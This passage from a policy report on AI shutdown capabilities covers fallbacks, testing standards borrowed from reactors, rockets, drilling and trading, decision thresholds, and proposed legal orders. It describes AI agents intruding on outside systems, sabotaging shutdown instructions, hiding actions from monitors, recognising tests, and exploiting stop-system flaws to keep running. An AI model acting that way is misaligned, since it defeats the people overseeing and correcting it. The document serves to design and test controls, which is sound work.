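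Some customers will refuse a clause that lets a supplier halt their business. Where full termination would cause significant loss, *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests narrowing the agent's scope instead, with notice periods and remedies agreed beforehand. A bank's agent, for example, might lose the ability to make payments but still be able to read accounts. This fallback is sensible for ordinary faults but poor for an agent that is attacking other systems, so the contract should specify which faults allow no notice period.

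An expiring permit is stronger than a promise to stop within 30 minutes, where a licensee will accept one, because the licensee's copy of the model stops when the permit expires, even if nobody responds to a request to stop it.

The shutdown must also preserve evidence. A company under an emergency order issued under the AI Kill Switch Act would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), and notify users as far as practicable. Homeland Security would then verify the stop through an audit, telemetry or an on-site inspection. Switching off a server erases anything stored only in its memory, so the company should continuously copy its logs to separate storage that the model cannot alter. Investigators will want the exact version that misbehaved, so engineers should store its weights where nobody can run them without permission.

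### Bringing dependent services to a safe state

An abrupt stop can do harm. Perez explains that operators of a chemical plant can't just cut the power, because the running process keeps heat and pressure in check and a sudden halt may release them. Instead, they shut the plant down in a fixed order. Machinery standards likewise distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop that cuts power only at the end.

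A frontier model needs both an immediate and a gradual shutdown. An immediate cut is usually right for the copy under suspicion. For healthy copies, the developer can refuse new tasks, give running ones a few minutes to finish, and then end inference. If an agent has withdrawn $2 million from one account but not yet deposited it in another, an immediate cut leaves the money in neither account, unless the bank's software completes or cancels the whole transfer. Perez notes that many deployed agents lack safeguards of this kind.

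The safe state depends on the service. If a hospital uses the model to rank incoming patients by urgency, its software should send each new case to a nurse when the model shuts down, and flag any assessment the model left unfinished. A power company needs staff who can balance the grid without the model, or older software already running alongside it. Customers have to build these fallbacks because the developer can't see inside their systems. The developer can refuse to sell to a critical service that has no fallback, and send a warning signal that the customer's software recognises.

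If a hundred companies all plan to fall back on the same rival model, they may overload it within minutes of the shutdown. Stix and colleagues advise organisations to assess in advance how failures could cascade through connected systems. A regulator is better placed than any one customer to see that many companies share a fallback.

Restarting also needs a plan. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger, and suggests first restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. Anthropic restored its two models in stages. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that the government had cited.

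### What a switch cannot recall

A shutdown capability works only on copies of a model that the developer or its partners can reach, so it cannot stop downloaded copies of open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. With a gap that small, shutting down a closed model also achieves less, because a criminal who loses access can switch to an open-weight model.

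A company that never published its weights is in the same position if they are stolen. The stolen copy appears in no inventory and, once the thief has removed the permit check, runs on machines that the developer can't find. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems confined to data centres, but are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. Models that run only on particular hardware would make stolen weights harder to use, but the paper places this idea in its lowest category of readiness, for technology without even working prototypes. For now, the security of the weights limits what a shutdown capability can do, so an auditor should examine the two together.

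Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has done. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes, other people and systems may already have acted on its outputs. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, and the water supply takes days to recover. Developers can make repairs easier by logging every outside action an agent takes, such as a payment or file change, so staff have a list to work through.

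### A time budget

People use a shutdown switch only once they know something is wrong. The illustrative figures below are for an agent that begins breaking into outside systems at midnight and takes 20 harmful actions a minute until it loses its credentials.

| Stage | What happens | Minutes | Share of total | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A monitor raises an alert after 40 minutes; an analyst opens it at 150 and confirms it at 180 | 180 | 63% | 3,600 |
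| Decision | The analyst reaches the duty manager, who consults two colleagues and checks which services depend on the model | 60 | 21% | 1,200 |
| Execution | Staff revoke the agent's credentials in 2 minutes, stop their own servers in 15, and wait for the slowest partner to stop the last copy | 45 | 16% | 40 |
| Total | | 285 | 100% | 4,840 |

Faster detection prevents far more harm than faster execution. Halving the execution time would save about 22 minutes and prevent almost no harm, because the agent loses its credentials near the start of that stage. Halving the 140 minutes between the alert and its confirmation would save 70 minutes and prevent 1,400 harmful actions. Detection can take far longer in practice. OpenAI needed four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, and with a delay that long, detection would take up 98% of the total time. An inspector who starts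 timing when someone gives the order to stop therefore leaves out detection and measures the least important stage.

The decision stage takes less time if the company has settled the hard questions beforehand. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and urged developers to write escalation protocols and rehearse them. Officials face the same problem. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran a crisis exercise four times with a simulated committee of the National Security Council, and participants put a detailed response plan among their first priorities (*Infinite Potential*, 2025). China already has a guide to emergency response for generative AI services, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025, according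 to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

Letting software take the first step reduces harm the most. If the monitor in the example had suspended the agent's credentials when it raised the alert, the agent would have taken 800 harmful actions instead of 4,840. Gruetzemacher favours automatic breakers like this for accidents that unfold faster than people can decide, and deliberate, authorised escalation against a system that is working to defeat its operators. Automatic breakers will sometimes trip unnecessarily, so a developer should begin with narrow, reversible actions. A mistaken three-hour suspension of one agent would inconvenience a customer, but shutting down the whole model could leave a hospital without a service it depends on.

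## Testing a shutdown capability, with standards from reactors, rockets, oil wells and trading

A developer with a shutdown capability still has to show that it works. One successful demonstration is weak evidence, because everyone involved was probably ready for it and a real emergency may require a different kind of stop. Nuclear power, rocketry, offshore drilling and securities trading all depend on emergency stops, and American regulators have spent decades deciding what proof to accept that they work. In three of these industries, official investigators have explained how a stop failed or was missing after earlier checks had found nothing wrong.

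### How many successful stops are enough

If a rocket veers towards a town, the launch team has seconds to destroy it or cut its engines with a flight termination system. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required an analysis showing that such a system had a predicted reliability of 0.999 at the 95 percent confidence level. Part 450 of Title 14 has since replaced those launch rules but keeps the figure for "highly reliable" flight safety systems.

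Reliability is the chance that the system works when needed, so 0.999 allows one failure in a thousand uses on average. A 95% confidence level means that a system with reliability below 0.999 would have at most a 5% chance of producing test results this good.

Suppose engineers test a stop n times and it never fails. A system with reliability R passes n independent tests in a row with probability R^n. The engineers need enough tests that a system with a reliability of only 0.999 would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

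0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

They therefore need 2,995 trials without a failure. Lower targets are far cheaper:

| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |

If one trial fails, the number of trials needed to show 0.999 reliability rises to about 4,740. If the engineers repair the fault, they must restart the count from zero, because the repaired system is a different one.

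An auditor can also use the formula to calculate the reliability that a drill record supports. A developer that drills once a month for a year without a failure has shown only that its reliability is at least 78%, at 95% confidence, since 0.78^12 is about 0.05. A year of weekly drills without a failure would raise that lower bound to 94%. The true reliability may be much higher, but the drills alone can't establish it.

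Testing a destruct system on 2,995 rocket launches would be impractical, so the rule calls for a predicted reliability. Engineers test the parts, combine the results in a statistical model, and look for any single fault that would disable the whole system. The prediction must include the ground equipment. The Code of Federal Regulations applied the same 0.999 to the command system on the ground, including its switches, software and transmitters, and its air conditioning if the system needs it to run reliably. When the equipment on board and the equipment on the ground must both work, their combined reliability is the product of the two, about 0.998. An AI shutdown may depend on more components. If it requires a monitor, a console, a credential service and a cloud partner, each with a reliability of 0.99, it will fail about once in 25 attempts.

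Launch regulators require 0.999 reliability only if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 expected casualties in areas the operator doesn't control, meaning an average of more than one casualty per hundred such failures (Federal Register, 2025). Between 0.001 and 0.01, a less demanding standard applies, though it is still severe: under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation*, no credible fault may increase the risk to the public. An AI regulator could copy these tiers, requiring 0.999 for agents that can operate a power grid and 0.99 for a model that only drafts letters. It would have to assign the tiers by judgment, because nobody can calculate expected casualties for an AI agent as engineers do for a rocket with a known path and fuel load.

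### Backups that fail together

A backup adds much less reliability when a single cause can disable both it and the main channel. Suppose each of two stop channels fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together 0.01% of the time. If instead a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, that cause alone disables both channels 0.1% of the time. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each channel, are independent and coincide another 0.0081% of the time. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for fully independent channels.

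Adding a third channel of the same kind hardly helps, because the shared cause still disables all three 0.1% of the time. If the shared cause accounts for a hundredth of each channel's failures instead of a tenth, two channels fail together only about 0.02% of the time. Making the second channel different from the first is therefore a better use of money than adding a third.

The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey came close to a disaster in 1983 when its automatic emergency shutdown failed. An emergency shutdown, or trip, drops control rods into the reactor core to stop the chain reaction. At Salem's Unit 1, opening either of two circuit breakers would cut the current that held the rods up. On 22 and 25 February, both breakers failed to open on an automatic signal. *Issue 75*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance of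 the relays that open the breakers. On 25 February, according to the NRC, an operator tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds after the automatic trip failed, and the reactor was running at only 12% power.

Staff had serviced the breakers in January, after one at the neighbouring Unit 2 had failed. The NRC found that the work orders classed the job as not safety related, so nobody reviewed the quality of the work. Each breaker had two different devices for opening it, but the automatic signal operated only the type that had worn out. The NRC's *Failures of the Undervoltage Trip Function of Reactor Trip System Breakers* (1983) records that San Onofre, in California, reported failures of its own trip breakers that March.

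Nobody recognised the failure of 22 February until the second one, three days later. Operators had also tripped the reactor by hand on the 22nd, and the staff investigated why that had been necessary without noticing that the automatic trip hadn't worked. An AI developer could make the same mistake if an engineer revokes an agent's credentials seconds after an automatic breaker should have done so. Because the agent stops, the developer may not notice that the breaker failed. The developer should therefore check which mechanism stopped the agent after every real stop.

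The NRC responded by requiring better maintenance and more diverse equipment. Plants had to test trip components after maintenance, before returning them to service, and test the different trip features independently. Under the 1984 rule on failed trips, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, reactors from two manufacturers must also have a second scram system. It must work differently from the first and be independent of it, from the sensor's output to the point where power to the rods stops. Boiling-water reactors need another way to insert the rods, and a system that can pump in a neutron-absorbing liquid if the rods don't move.

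At an NRC meeting on the Salem findings, one participant, W. Kerr, asked how a second scram system would solve a problem of poor maintenance and poor management. Careless staff can neglect both systems, but a different mechanism wears out in a different way, so the same neglect is less likely to disable both at once. The rule still allows both systems to use the same sensors. An AI developer that copied it exactly could have two working ways to stop a model but only one monitor to trigger them, and neither would be triggered if that monitor failed to detect a problem.

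Even in nuclear power, there is too little operating experience to show how reliable the trip system is. The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* found no total failure since 1984. Its models estimate the chance of failure at between about 2 and 57 in a million demands. Confirming even the higher figure from real trips would take about 52,600 trips without a failure. American reactors have each tripped automatically about once every two years since 1997, so a hundred reactors would need roughly a thousand years to reach that number. The estimates come from component tests, combined in a model that includes shared failures.

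The same study explains why the stop has to be automatic. In some reactors, pressure would pass a critical limit 47 seconds after a failed trip, and NRC staff held that safety plans should not rely on an operator during the first ten minutes.

### Tests that pass on broken equipment

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams on the seabed, should have sealed the well. As a last resort, it had a blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the drill pipe and close the hole. An automatic "deadman" system was meant to trigger them if the preventer lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig. The well flowed for 87 days (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer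 Failed*).

The deadman had two control units, called the blue and yellow pods, and either could fire it. Both had wiring faults, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014). In the blue pod, the bad wiring drained a battery, and the pod failed. In the yellow pod, someone had miswired a valve so that its two coils, which should have worked together, opposed each other and would have kept the valve shut. The yellow pod probably worked only because a flat battery in the same pod disabled one coil, which let the other open the valve.

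The board concludes that the blades most likely closed that night. But pressure had buckled the drill pipe and pushed it off centre, so the blades cut only part of it and the well stayed open. Other investigators doubted that the deadman had fired, and the board doesn't rule out every rival account. If the board is right, the control system could have passed a test on the day of the accident even though the preventer was unable to seal the well.

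Neither regulations nor industry guidance required anyone to test the deadman. The crew tested the preventer every week, but an ordinary test closed the shear ram at low pressure, while in an emergency a separate high-pressure circuit would close it. For most of the drilling, the crew had also used pipe thicker than the ram's blades could reliably cut. A developer makes a similar mistake if it practises shutdown by stopping a few idle servers and then assumes it could stop a model with a million users and ten thousand running agents.

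After the accident, industry guidance called for deadman tests, but the board found that they could still miss the faults. Crews cut the power and hydraulic supply and watched for the ram to close. Since either pod could close it, the test would pass even if one pod had failed. The manufacturer's factory test was better because it checked each electronic module alone. The tester cut the power, waited 30 seconds to confirm that nothing happened, then cut the hydraulic pressure and checked that the system fired within 15 seconds. A second test reversed the order. The 30-second wait matters as much as the firing, because people will soon be tempted to disconnect a stop that triggers without good cause.

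The board had seen a misleading test before, at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion in 2005 followed the failure of a high-liquid-level alarm. The manufacturer's instructions were to test the alarm by raising the liquid, but technicians had pushed its float up with a metal rod, which hid a defect in the float. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it tests its monitor by sending a fake alert straight to the on-duty analyst, because this doesn't show whether the monitor would notice a real attack.

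Today's drilling rules are far more specific. The Code of Federal Regulations section *What are the BOP system testing requirements?* requires companies to pressure-test most of the blowout preventer (BOP) system every 14 days and the blind shear rams every 30. They must test the deadman and the manual emergency disconnect separately before installing a preventer, and test the deadman again on the seabed. They must alternate routine tests between two control stations so that each station operates both pods. Companies must also give the regulator 72 hours' notice of the main installation tests so that officials can watch. The equipment must hold pressure for five minutes on a recorded chart, or the company must repair and retest it. The section still doesn't require crews to fire the deadman from each pod alone, the test most likely to have exposed the faults at Macondo.

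Design rules also changed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the requirements for a subsea BOP system?* requires a subsea blowout preventer (BOP) to have two shear rams, a way to centre the pipe between the blades, and a way for staff on the rig to check the batteries. After a repair, an independent third party must certify the system before drilling resumes. Under the Code's *What are the general requirements for BOP systems and system components?*, a company that modifies the controls in a way that alters the approved drawings must suspend operations until an official agrees. Companies must also report any equipment failure within 30 days of identifying it and begin an investigation within 90 days of the failure. In February 2026 the regulator proposed extending the 90 days to 120, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control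 Rule*, but the limit in force in August was still 90 days.

A hidden fault lasts, on average, for half the interval between tests. If a switch breaks unnoticed once every two years and staff test it monthly, it will be out of order for about two weeks in that period, or 2% of the time. Weekly tests reduce that to 0.5%. After Salem, the NRC used this kind of calculation to set test intervals for trip breakers, based on their failure records and a target for the share of time they could be unavailable.

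Tests interrupt work and wear out equipment, so more testing isn't always better. A study described in the Federal Register (1997) found no statistical difference in failure rates between blowout preventers tested at least weekly and those tested every 8 to 14 days, and the regulator then allowed up to 14 days between tests. That was a reasonable use of the evidence, although a limited sample can miss a real difference.

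### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Trading is the closest comparison because it also involves stopping software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule requires a broker connected directly to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, including limits that automatically block orders once the firm has committed too much money. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The phrase "reasonably designed" makes this a standard, so a broker that has controls can still break the rule if they are poor.

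Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one server, and no procedure required a colleague to check. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched the function on. Years before the installation, programmers had moved the counter that the old function used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since.

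When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Over 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight had time to prevent it. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the error, but nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30, because Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. Senior staff then saw huge positions building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the firm's limits or raise alarms, and it had no connection to the servers sending the orders. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies at one of its trading groups, but had never fitted one to the order router.

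Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept sending orders. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Staff who roll back an AI model without having rehearsed the process may likewise restore a fault.

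The firm had reviewed its controls the year before and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the SEC observed when it announced the case that the review largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. The review didn't cover what would happen if the order router itself malfunctioned, so it couldn't reveal that a control was missing. An auditor of an AI developer should start with a list of things that could go wrong and ask which stop covers each. Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when leftover test data cost it nearly $7.5 million, but it corrected that problem without looking for similar ones.

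The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of the loss, and required it to hire an independent consultant. The loss was a much stronger deterrent because it fell on the careless firm itself. An AI developer whose agents attack someone else's network may bear little of the loss, so a penalty on that scale would do less to change its behaviour.

### A test plan for an AI developer

These cases suggest a programme of five kinds of test. The test intervals are a starting point, and a developer should adjust them as it learns how often its equipment fails.

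| Test | How to run it | How often | A failure it could have exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | Disable the other stop mechanisms and use one alone | Daily, by software | A dead pod hidden by a working one (Deepwater Horizon) |
| Live drill | Stop copies that are serving real users | Monthly for part of the service; twice a year for a whole model | Weekly tests that skipped the emergency circuit (Deepwater Horizon) |
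| Unannounced drill | Imitate an attack at a random hour and wait for staff to notice | Every three months | 97 unread emails (Knight) |
| Witnessed drill | Let an outsider choose the time and the copies | Yearly | A review that only listed existing controls (Knight) |
| Retest | Repeat the component tests before a changed system returns to service | After every relevant change | Faulty breakers after servicing (Salem) |

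Component tests cover each part of the shutdown system, such as the permits, the gateway and the credential service. To test an expiring permit, for example, software cuts one server off from the console and checks that the server stops on time and doesn't restart. A matching test confirms that a connected server keeps running and that a forged stop order has no effect. A developer testing 100 servers a day would reach 2,995 trials in a month. But those servers all run the same permit software, and one bug could disable every permit at once. The trials would show that single servers rarely fail to stop, but they would provide much weaker evidence about the whole fleet, for the same reason that Salem's second breaker provided little reassurance.

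Live drills check whether the parts work together under a real load. The developer can begin with one region, after moving customers who run critical services to their fallbacks, and later extend the drill to the fallbacks if those customers agree. A full-scale drill can interrupt service for millions of people, but developers already retire old models regularly. They could use the emergency procedure to withdraw each one, time the withdrawal, and get a complete trial with little extra disruption.

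In an unannounced drill, a small team sets up an agent that imitates an attack on dummy systems, without telling anyone on duty. The team measures the shutdown time from the agent's first bad action, so that it includes the time staff take to detect the problem and decide what to do. Some drills should take place at night or on a public holiday, and in some the person who normally orders a shutdown should be unreachable. The team needs a way to call off the drill if a real emergency begins.

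An outside witness makes it harder for a company to rehearse one easy stop and present it as typical. The test would not surprise the people on duty if they received the drilling rule's 72 hours' notice, so the developer should tell only the regulator and a few named managers. The witness should choose copies from the inventory at random and use a source the developer doesn't control, such as the cloud company's usage records, to check that they have stopped. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board warns that without a regulator's involvement, independent verification could amount to one company paying another to call it safe. A regulator could reduce that risk by assigning the witness.

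The record of each drill should give the times of the first bad action, the alert, the decision to stop, the last use of the agent's credentials and the shutdown of the last copy. A limit fixed before the drill, such as "every copy stopped within 15 minutes", is a better test than an average, because nine stops of two minutes and one of three hours average about 20 minutes. By the earlier formula, if 59 independent drills all meet the limit, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of its stops would. The developer should also report failed drills. A dated record would also show when the AI Kill Switch Act's 30 days for correcting a technical defect began.

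Developers should list in writing the changes that require a retest, or staff will decide in a hurry that a change is too small to matter. The list should include any new model version, cloud partner or agent tool, and any change to the login system or to the software that restarts failed servers. A second person should check that every server received the change, a step the SEC thought could have averted Knight's losses. The release system can enforce the retest by blocking user traffic to a new version until that version passes.

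### Where the comparison fails

A drilling company can suspend work while an official approves a change to its controls, but AI companies may change their models, tools or servers every week. The formula assumes that every trial tests the same system, so a developer that wanted to show 0.999 reliability afresh between weekly releases would need 428 successful trials a day. Software can run that many tests on a component, but no company can hold 428 live drills a day. A practical solution is to build the shutdown system separately from the product and change it rarely, so that evidence about it accumulates while the model changes. Retests can then focus on the connections between the two.

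Reliability figures also describe faults that occur by chance, whereas a capable AI system may change its behaviour in response to a test or a shutdown attempt. Some models can recognise a test, which a reactor can't, so good behaviour in a drill is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a real shutdown. The problem is smaller if the shutdown method works without the model's cooperation, as cutting a server's power does.

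A rare flaw in a shutdown system still matters, because an agent that is trying to keep running won't choose its moment at random. Suppose a stop fails only when two credentials expire in the same second, which happens once in 10,000 trials. The system would probably pass 2,995 random tests, yet an agent that discovered the flaw could exploit it every time. Developers therefore also need hostile drills, in which a security team takes the same access as an agent and tries to keep a copy running after the order to stop. A list of the routes the team tried and the ones that worked is more useful than a percentage, because an agent needs only one open route to keep running.

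## When to shut down and who may order it

A shutdown capability that passes every drill is of little use if nobody knows when to use it. Either the developer or a government may decide to shut a model down. The developer can stop its own model at any time, so it needs a way to recognise when it should. A government needs legal authority to order a shutdown, so the law has to specify the grounds for an order, which official decides and how the company can challenge it.

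### Conditions written in advance

SB 1047 would have left the decision to shut down with the developer. Its safety and security protocol would have had to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown, and the developer would have had to follow the protocol as written. The bill gave no state official the power to order a shutdown directly, so the attorney general would have had to ask a court to order one.

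It makes sense to write the shutdown conditions before an incident, because during one managers can always find a reason to delay, such as incomplete evidence, customer complaints or lost revenue. But SB 1047 did not prescribe any particular conditions, and since the developer would have had to obey whatever it wrote, its lawyers would probably have advised it to keep the conditions vague.

"We will shut the model down if it poses an unacceptable risk" is no help to an analyst at three in the morning, because it only restates the question. A usable condition names something that a person or a monitor can observe, the action that follows, who takes it, and how long they have. For example:

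- If an agent uses a credential that nobody issued to it, software suspends that agent at once.
- An analyst then has 30 minutes to find an innocent explanation. If she finds none, or runs out of time, the duty manager cuts off every agent that has the same tools.
- If agents belonging to two or more customers behave this way, or any agent gains access to the model's weights, the duty manager shuts down the whole model.
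- The model restarts only after engineers have found the cause and two named people have approved the restart.

These conditions refer to the agent's behavior, because staff can rarely measure harm while it is happening. Staff might not know that a condition such as "damage above $1 million" had been met until an insurer added up the losses weeks later.

OpenAI already has a time limit of this kind. It told 31 members of Congress on 2 September that its staff have 30 minutes to verify an alert, and that it is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases (Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*). An auditor should check whether the agent loses its access by default when the 30 minutes run out. If it doesn't, a slow analyst can extend the limit indefinitely.

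### When a stop is worth its cost

A developer can choose its conditions by comparing the harm a stop would prevent with the harm it would cause. It should stop the model when

p × L × s > C

where p is the probability of the loss if nobody acts, L is the size of the loss, s is the share of it that stopping would avert, and C is the cost of stopping. Suppose a shutdown would cost $150 million and avert half of a $10 billion loss. It is justified when p is above 150 / (10,000 × 0.5), or 3%.

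L and C must both include harm to other people. If a developer counts only its own legal liability in L, it will shut the model down too late. C must cover harm to those who depend on the model, such as a hospital, as well as the developer's lost revenue. Deaths also need a dollar value, which is uncomfortable to assign, but American agencies do so when they assess safety rules. The share of harm that a shutdown averts is usually well below one, because some of the damage has already happened and criminals may switch to another model.

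The 3% figure assumes that the only alternative is to do nothing. Usually the developer has cheaper options, and it should compare a full shutdown with the best of those. The table uses invented costs for the same $10 billion loss:

| Step | Cost | Share of loss averted | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the previous step above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the suspect account | $1 million | 30% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
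| Cut off outside tools for all agents | $30 million | 40% | 0.75% | 2.9% |
| Shut down the whole model | $150 million | 50% | 3% | 12% |

Moving from the second step to the third costs another $120 million and averts another $1 billion of the loss, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of the loss is above 12%. At 5%, the developer should cut off the tools and leave the model running.

A short pause also costs less than a long one. If the $150 million represents three days without the model, one hour costs about $2 million. If an hour is enough to find out whether the threat is real, pausing for that hour makes sense at a probability of only about 0.04%. The case for pausing is weaker if restarting is slow or if a brief interruption ruins customers' work.

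A single alert rarely justifies a full shutdown. If 100 of a million agent runs are real attacks, a monitor that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of innocent runs will raise 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so the chance that any one alert is real is about 0.9%. Even if every attack would lead to the full loss, a 0.9% chance justifies only suspending the account. If an analyst can then dismiss 95% of the false alerts without dismissing any real ones, the chance that a remaining alert is real rises to about 15%, which is enough to justify shutting down the model.

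Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely during an emergency, but a rough estimate is often enough. Three analysts who put the risk at 15%, 30% and 60% should all still choose the same action. The arithmetic is most useful beforehand, for deciding which observations should trigger which step.

### A federal order under the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a company to act after a "covered incident". The bill text, published by the U.S. Congress, lists four kinds:

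1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
2. Conduct by the model that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A loss-of-control scenario, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

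Only the second kind requires harm. If an agent left one harmless command out of its activity log, that might count as concealing an action, and the company would have to report it within 15 days. Homeland Security could receive thousands of these reports, so the rule implementing the bill should set a minimum level of seriousness for reporting.

Before an order can be issued, the Secretary of Homeland Security must find that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary acts through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto. The bill sets no standard of proof and does not require a hearing before the order.

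The Secretary may then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a shutdown. Proportionality is measured only against the incident. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rule on shutdown capability, but the Secretary need not do so when issuing an order. The Secretary must therefore consider the left side of the formula but may ignore C. The bill sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting it.

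Once the company confirms that it has complied, the department must verify this. It must also report to Congress on the finding, the actions it ordered and the company concerned, though the bill gives no deadline for the report.

A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days from the petition to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that uses the full 48 hours could therefore be offline for a week before it gets an answer, which would cost $350 million at the earlier example's rate of $50 million a day. A company can save almost two days by drafting a petition and gathering evidence of how a shutdown would affect its customers in advance.

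The company may also ask the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. The bill doesn't require it to petition the Secretary first. The D.C. Circuit generally treats an agency's decision as unfinished while the same party is asking the agency to reconsider, so a company that wants a quick ruling may do better to go straight to court. The judges could suspend the order during the case, but they would look for a likely legal error and irreparable harm, and they tend to defer to the government on national security. The bill gives customers no right of appeal, even if the order shuts down a service they depend on.

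Penalties reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The higher limit also applies to a company that stops its model on time but erases the operating records. A company earning $20 billion a year from a model takes in about $55 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to obey. The Secretary can also refer the case to the Attorney General, who can seek a court order.

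### The two limits on federal orders

The bill excludes anything that happens in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave under controlled conditions) or in "other structured testing". Without some exclusion, companies would have to report every test in which they provoked a model into hiding something, and they might run fewer tests. But developers usually discover such behaviour in tests. If a model sabotaged shutdown instructions in 30% of its test runs and the company was about to release it anyway, Homeland Security could not intervene.

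The exclusion might cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which prompted the bill. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Roll Call, the intrusion happened during an internal evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The government would answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that control ended when the agents reached the internet. That reading is more sensible, but OpenAI could still argue that the evaluation was "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Congress could settle the question by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

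The second limit is that an order must follow an incident. An order can still come before anyone is harmed if an agent hides its actions or reaches its own weights, because either counts as an incident. The limit matters more for misuse. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen is pursuing the terrorist's goal, so the case fits poorly under loss of control, and Homeland Security would probably have to wait for ten deaths before ordering a shutdown.

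A weakness in a model's safeguards is not one of the bill's four kinds of incident either. In a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu, the sponsors present the bill as a response to the Hugging Face intrusion, the June dispute over Anthropic's models, and future cases where a model "has insufficient guardrails". But the government acted in June because of a demonstration that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Read strictly, the bill would not have authorised a stop then, and whether it would have authorised one in July is debatable.

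Elsewhere, the bill would have the Secretary consider requiring companies to prepare measures for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. Congress could apply the same test to narrow government orders, such as an order to suspend one account or delay a release, and make those orders expire after a few days.

### Powers already in force

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Without waiting for an incident, it can tell a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model from the market. It can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a serious and substantiated concern. An independent scientific panel can alert it to a danger. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a demand up to 3% of its worldwide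 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This procedure is better suited to a months-long dispute than to an attack that lasts hours. The Act sets no emergency timetable for these measures and encourages the Commission to talk with the provider first. A withdrawal also applies only to the European market, so the model could keep running in the United States. Because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, the Commission may have no authority over an agent that escapes from a pre-release test.

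The United States used a power that was not designed for AI. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received the Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department did not publish the letter, but its legal basis is most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the department had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chip technology to China. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, so the order could cover Anthropic's own foreign employees.

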